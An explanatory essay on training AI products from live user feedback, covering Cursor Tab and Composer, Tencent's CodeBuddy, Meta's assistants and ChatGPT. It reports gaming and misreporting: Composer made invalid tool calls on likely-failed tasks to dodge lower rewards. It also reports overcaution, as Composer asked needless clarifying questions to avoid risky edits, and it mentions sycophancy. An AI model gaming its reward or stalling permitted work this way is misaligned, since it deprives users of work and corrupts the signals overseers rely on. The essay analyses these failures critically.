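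OpenAI has also had trouble with rewards that don't come from users. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's usual tests didn't clearly reveal the problem. The habit was mostly harmless, but it suggests that a badly designed reward can affect far more users than the developer intended.

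### Suggestions that programmers accept

The strongest evidence that live feedback can improve a product comes from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains it on acceptances and rejections.

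They give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, then

expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. If it didn't, the model might learn to offer only trivial completions, such as a closing bracket, which programmers nearly always accept.

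The training method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, because reactions to an older model's suggestions no longer show how the current one should change. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users before taking the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. Suppose programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions. They would now see 79 and still accept about 30, so rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That is a useful improvement, but it comes from choosing better when to make a suggestion, and the suggestions themselves need not be better.

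### Edits that programmers keep

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands at a programmer's request. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argued that a programmer is much harder to simulate than the programmer's computer. Cursor therefore trains Composer on real sessions. It converts users' responses to the current version into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for loss of skill, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

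In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Response time also fell, by 10.3%. Some users may have complained less because they waited less, so the test doesn't show how much the model's work improved.

Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. One involved its calls to tools, such as one that reads a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid a lower reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

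Composer's other trick was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. This was harder to recognise as a fault, since asking is often the right thing to do. But nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too much, and the rate of edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward. The assistants that Meta trained on hearts asked too few questions. Neither product's reward measured whether a question was useful.

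Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will react badly. If the reward captures what users want, they say, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But the agent learned to avoid edits because the reward did not capture this, and according to the post, monitoring uncovered the problem. Avoiding difficult edits can even improve a published measure, since more of the agent's remaining edits will probably survive. The 2.28% gain would therefore be easier to interpret alongside the number of edits that each version made.

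### Learning from the finished code

Whether a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion doesn't show what the model should have written. CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese technology company Tencent, learns from the code that programmers end up with. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system records the code before and after the cursor when CodeBuddy makes a suggestion. It then tracks the gap between them until the programmer changes the surrounding code or moves to another file. The code in the gap at that point is a record of what the programmer wanted there.

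A language model trims this code to a piece short enough to check in seconds, and another step removes faulty or unsafe examples. The completion model then learns to produce the trimmed code directly. Some examples are empty, to teach it when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best, and a larger share made the model suggest code too rarely.

Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, whose code was not used in training, the rate was 25.0% with the original model and 37.6% with the new one, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent Cloud's programmers.

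Acceptance rose by more than a third, but AI-written code grew more slowly as a share of all code, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company and from 36.1% to 40.6% outside it. The model is therefore probably making fewer or shorter suggestions. As with Tab, part of the gain seems to come from suggesting code more selectively.

The study can't show how much the programmers' corrections contributed, because Dong and colleagues compare their model with one trained on a fixed collection of code. Their model therefore also had the advantage of examples that closely resembled its everyday work, and that advantage explained nearly all of the improvement in the eBay study. A fairer control would be a model trained on equally recent code that the same users wrote without a suggestion to correct.

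Finished code can also be a poor target. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a quick fix the programmer intends to replace. They don't discuss the risk that a programmer will accept a suggestion without noticing a mistake in it. The mistake can then become a training example, and the model will learn to repeat it.

### When live feedback works

| Product | Signal from users | Pace of updates | Reported gain | Reported problem |
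|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | Separate experiment | Up to 28% more hearts | Needless goodbyes, less helpful replies |
| Meta's characters | Thumbs-up and continued chat, to select examples | Eight releases in nine months | Up to 19.4% more use per active user | Less use with version 12 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs, added to other rewards | Five major updates in a year | Positive A/B test, no figures | Sycophancy |
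| Cursor Tab | Suggestions accepted or rejected | Every two hours or less | 28% higher acceptance rate | None |
| Cursor Composer | Edits and responses to them | About every five hours | 2.28% more edits kept | Broken tool calls, avoided edits |
| CodeBuddy | Finished code | Not stated | Acceptance up ten points | None |

The coding products had the most convincing gains, and their signals are closer to what the user is trying to achieve. A programmer who keeps an edit has to work with the resulting code, whereas a heart commits the user to nothing and may express gratitude, amusement or a goodbye. Some business systems can learn from the outcome itself. *SalesLoop* (2026) describes a system that ranks potential customers for sales staff and learns from which of them buy. In a 160-day A/B test, sales rose by 4.7% in one market and 8.7% in another. But this signal is close to the seller's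 goal, and a purchase counts as a success even if the customer regrets it.

Feedback is also more reliable when consequences appear quickly. Code that doesn't run usually fails within minutes, and Composer receives a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Someone who follows bad advice about a marriage may not find out for months, long after giving the thumbs-up. But quick feedback misses mistakes that take longer to appear, such as a security flaw that a programmer discovers a year after keeping an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, although each response will then apply to a complete piece of work.

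The best evidence for frequent updates comes from Meta's characters. In an A/B test, Nie and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether their training prompts came from conversations with the latest version or with older ones. The model trained on recent prompts got 10.6% more use per active user. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch of data but only 57.2% of those in October's. Retraining on the October batch raised accuracy there to 72.1%. The initial drop could reflect new conversations and new model behaviour as well as shifting preferences.

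Frequent updates aren't always necessary, however. CodeBuddy improved with a fixed set of 50,000 examples in most of its experiments. Frequent updates also carry a risk, because a system that retrains every five hours will exploit a faulty reward sooner than one that retrains every few months. But if someone notices the fault, the developer can also correct it sooner.

In most of these cases, the developer noticed a fault by looking at something other than the trained signal. Meta's researchers read replies and counted goodbyes, and its character team compared two reward models. Cursor tracked how often Composer made edits. OpenAI's expert testers also provided an independent check, but the company gave more weight to the A/B test. Such a check can prevent a bad release only if the company acts on it even when users seem pleased.

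These cases can't show which of the four conditions matters most, because Cursor's products combined all of them and the failures involved conversation, where good signals are harder to find. It would help to compare them with a coding assistant trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or a chatbot trained on what users say about its advice a month later.

### Why an A/B test can miss harm

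An A/B test is good evidence of cause because it assigns users to versions at random, which most of the earlier public deployments did not do. If enough people use each version and one group gives more thumbs-up, the new version almost certainly caused the difference. But the test shows effects only on the outcomes it measures.

Suppose a company tests an old and a new version of a chatbot, and 1,000 people ask each one for advice about a quarrel with a friend. The new version gets 550 thumbs-up ratings, compared with 500 for the old one, and 320 of its users return the next day, compared with 300. But 40 of its users damage the friendship by following the advice, compared with 20. If the company records only ratings and return visits, both results favour the new version. Testing more users would make the company more confident in those results, but no more likely to discover the harm, because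 it doesn't record what happens to the friendships.

The problem is worse when the model has been trained on the same signal that the A/B test measures. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the signal, whether or not it helps the user, and the test then checks whether the signal rose. The test can show that the reward model's predictions hold for real people, as in Meta's 28% increase in hearts, but not that hearts were the right thing to pursue. In Cheng and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, the more harmful chatbot would have won such a test on both ratings and intention to return.

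Some harm is also too rare for a small test to detect. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test with 10,000 people per version, that would be about seven people in each group. Even if a new version doubled the number to 14, the difference could easily be chance. Detecting such cases requires looking for them, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress when the sycophantic versions were in use.

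Other harm appears after the test ends or falls on people outside it, such as a colleague who has to repair the code. Companies could catch more of it by keeping a small group of users on the old version for several months and measuring outcomes not used in training. For a coding assistant, these could include bugs found later. For a chatbot, the company could ask a random sample of users what happened after they took its advice.

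### What the companies leave out

Independent evidence on live training is scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found that many papers described as "real-world" report only simulations or tests on past data. It argues that a convincing account of a live system should explain what the learning algorithm controlled, how it reached users, what safeguards and fallbacks the system had, and how the developers measured its effects.

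None of these companies provides all of that. OpenAI explains its release process but gives neither the weights of its reward signals nor any figures from the A/B test. Cursor doesn't state how many people took part in the Composer test, how uncertain the results are, or how it decides that a message expresses dissatisfaction. Neither Cursor, for Tab, nor Tencent, for CodeBuddy, says whether it randomly assigned programmers to the two models.

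Meta's paper on hearts is the most informative because its three assistants differed only in the weight on the user signal, so the change in hearts directly measures the effect of training on them. Han and colleagues chose hearts because hearts predicted whether people would stay, but they don't report whether more people stayed with the heart-trained assistants.
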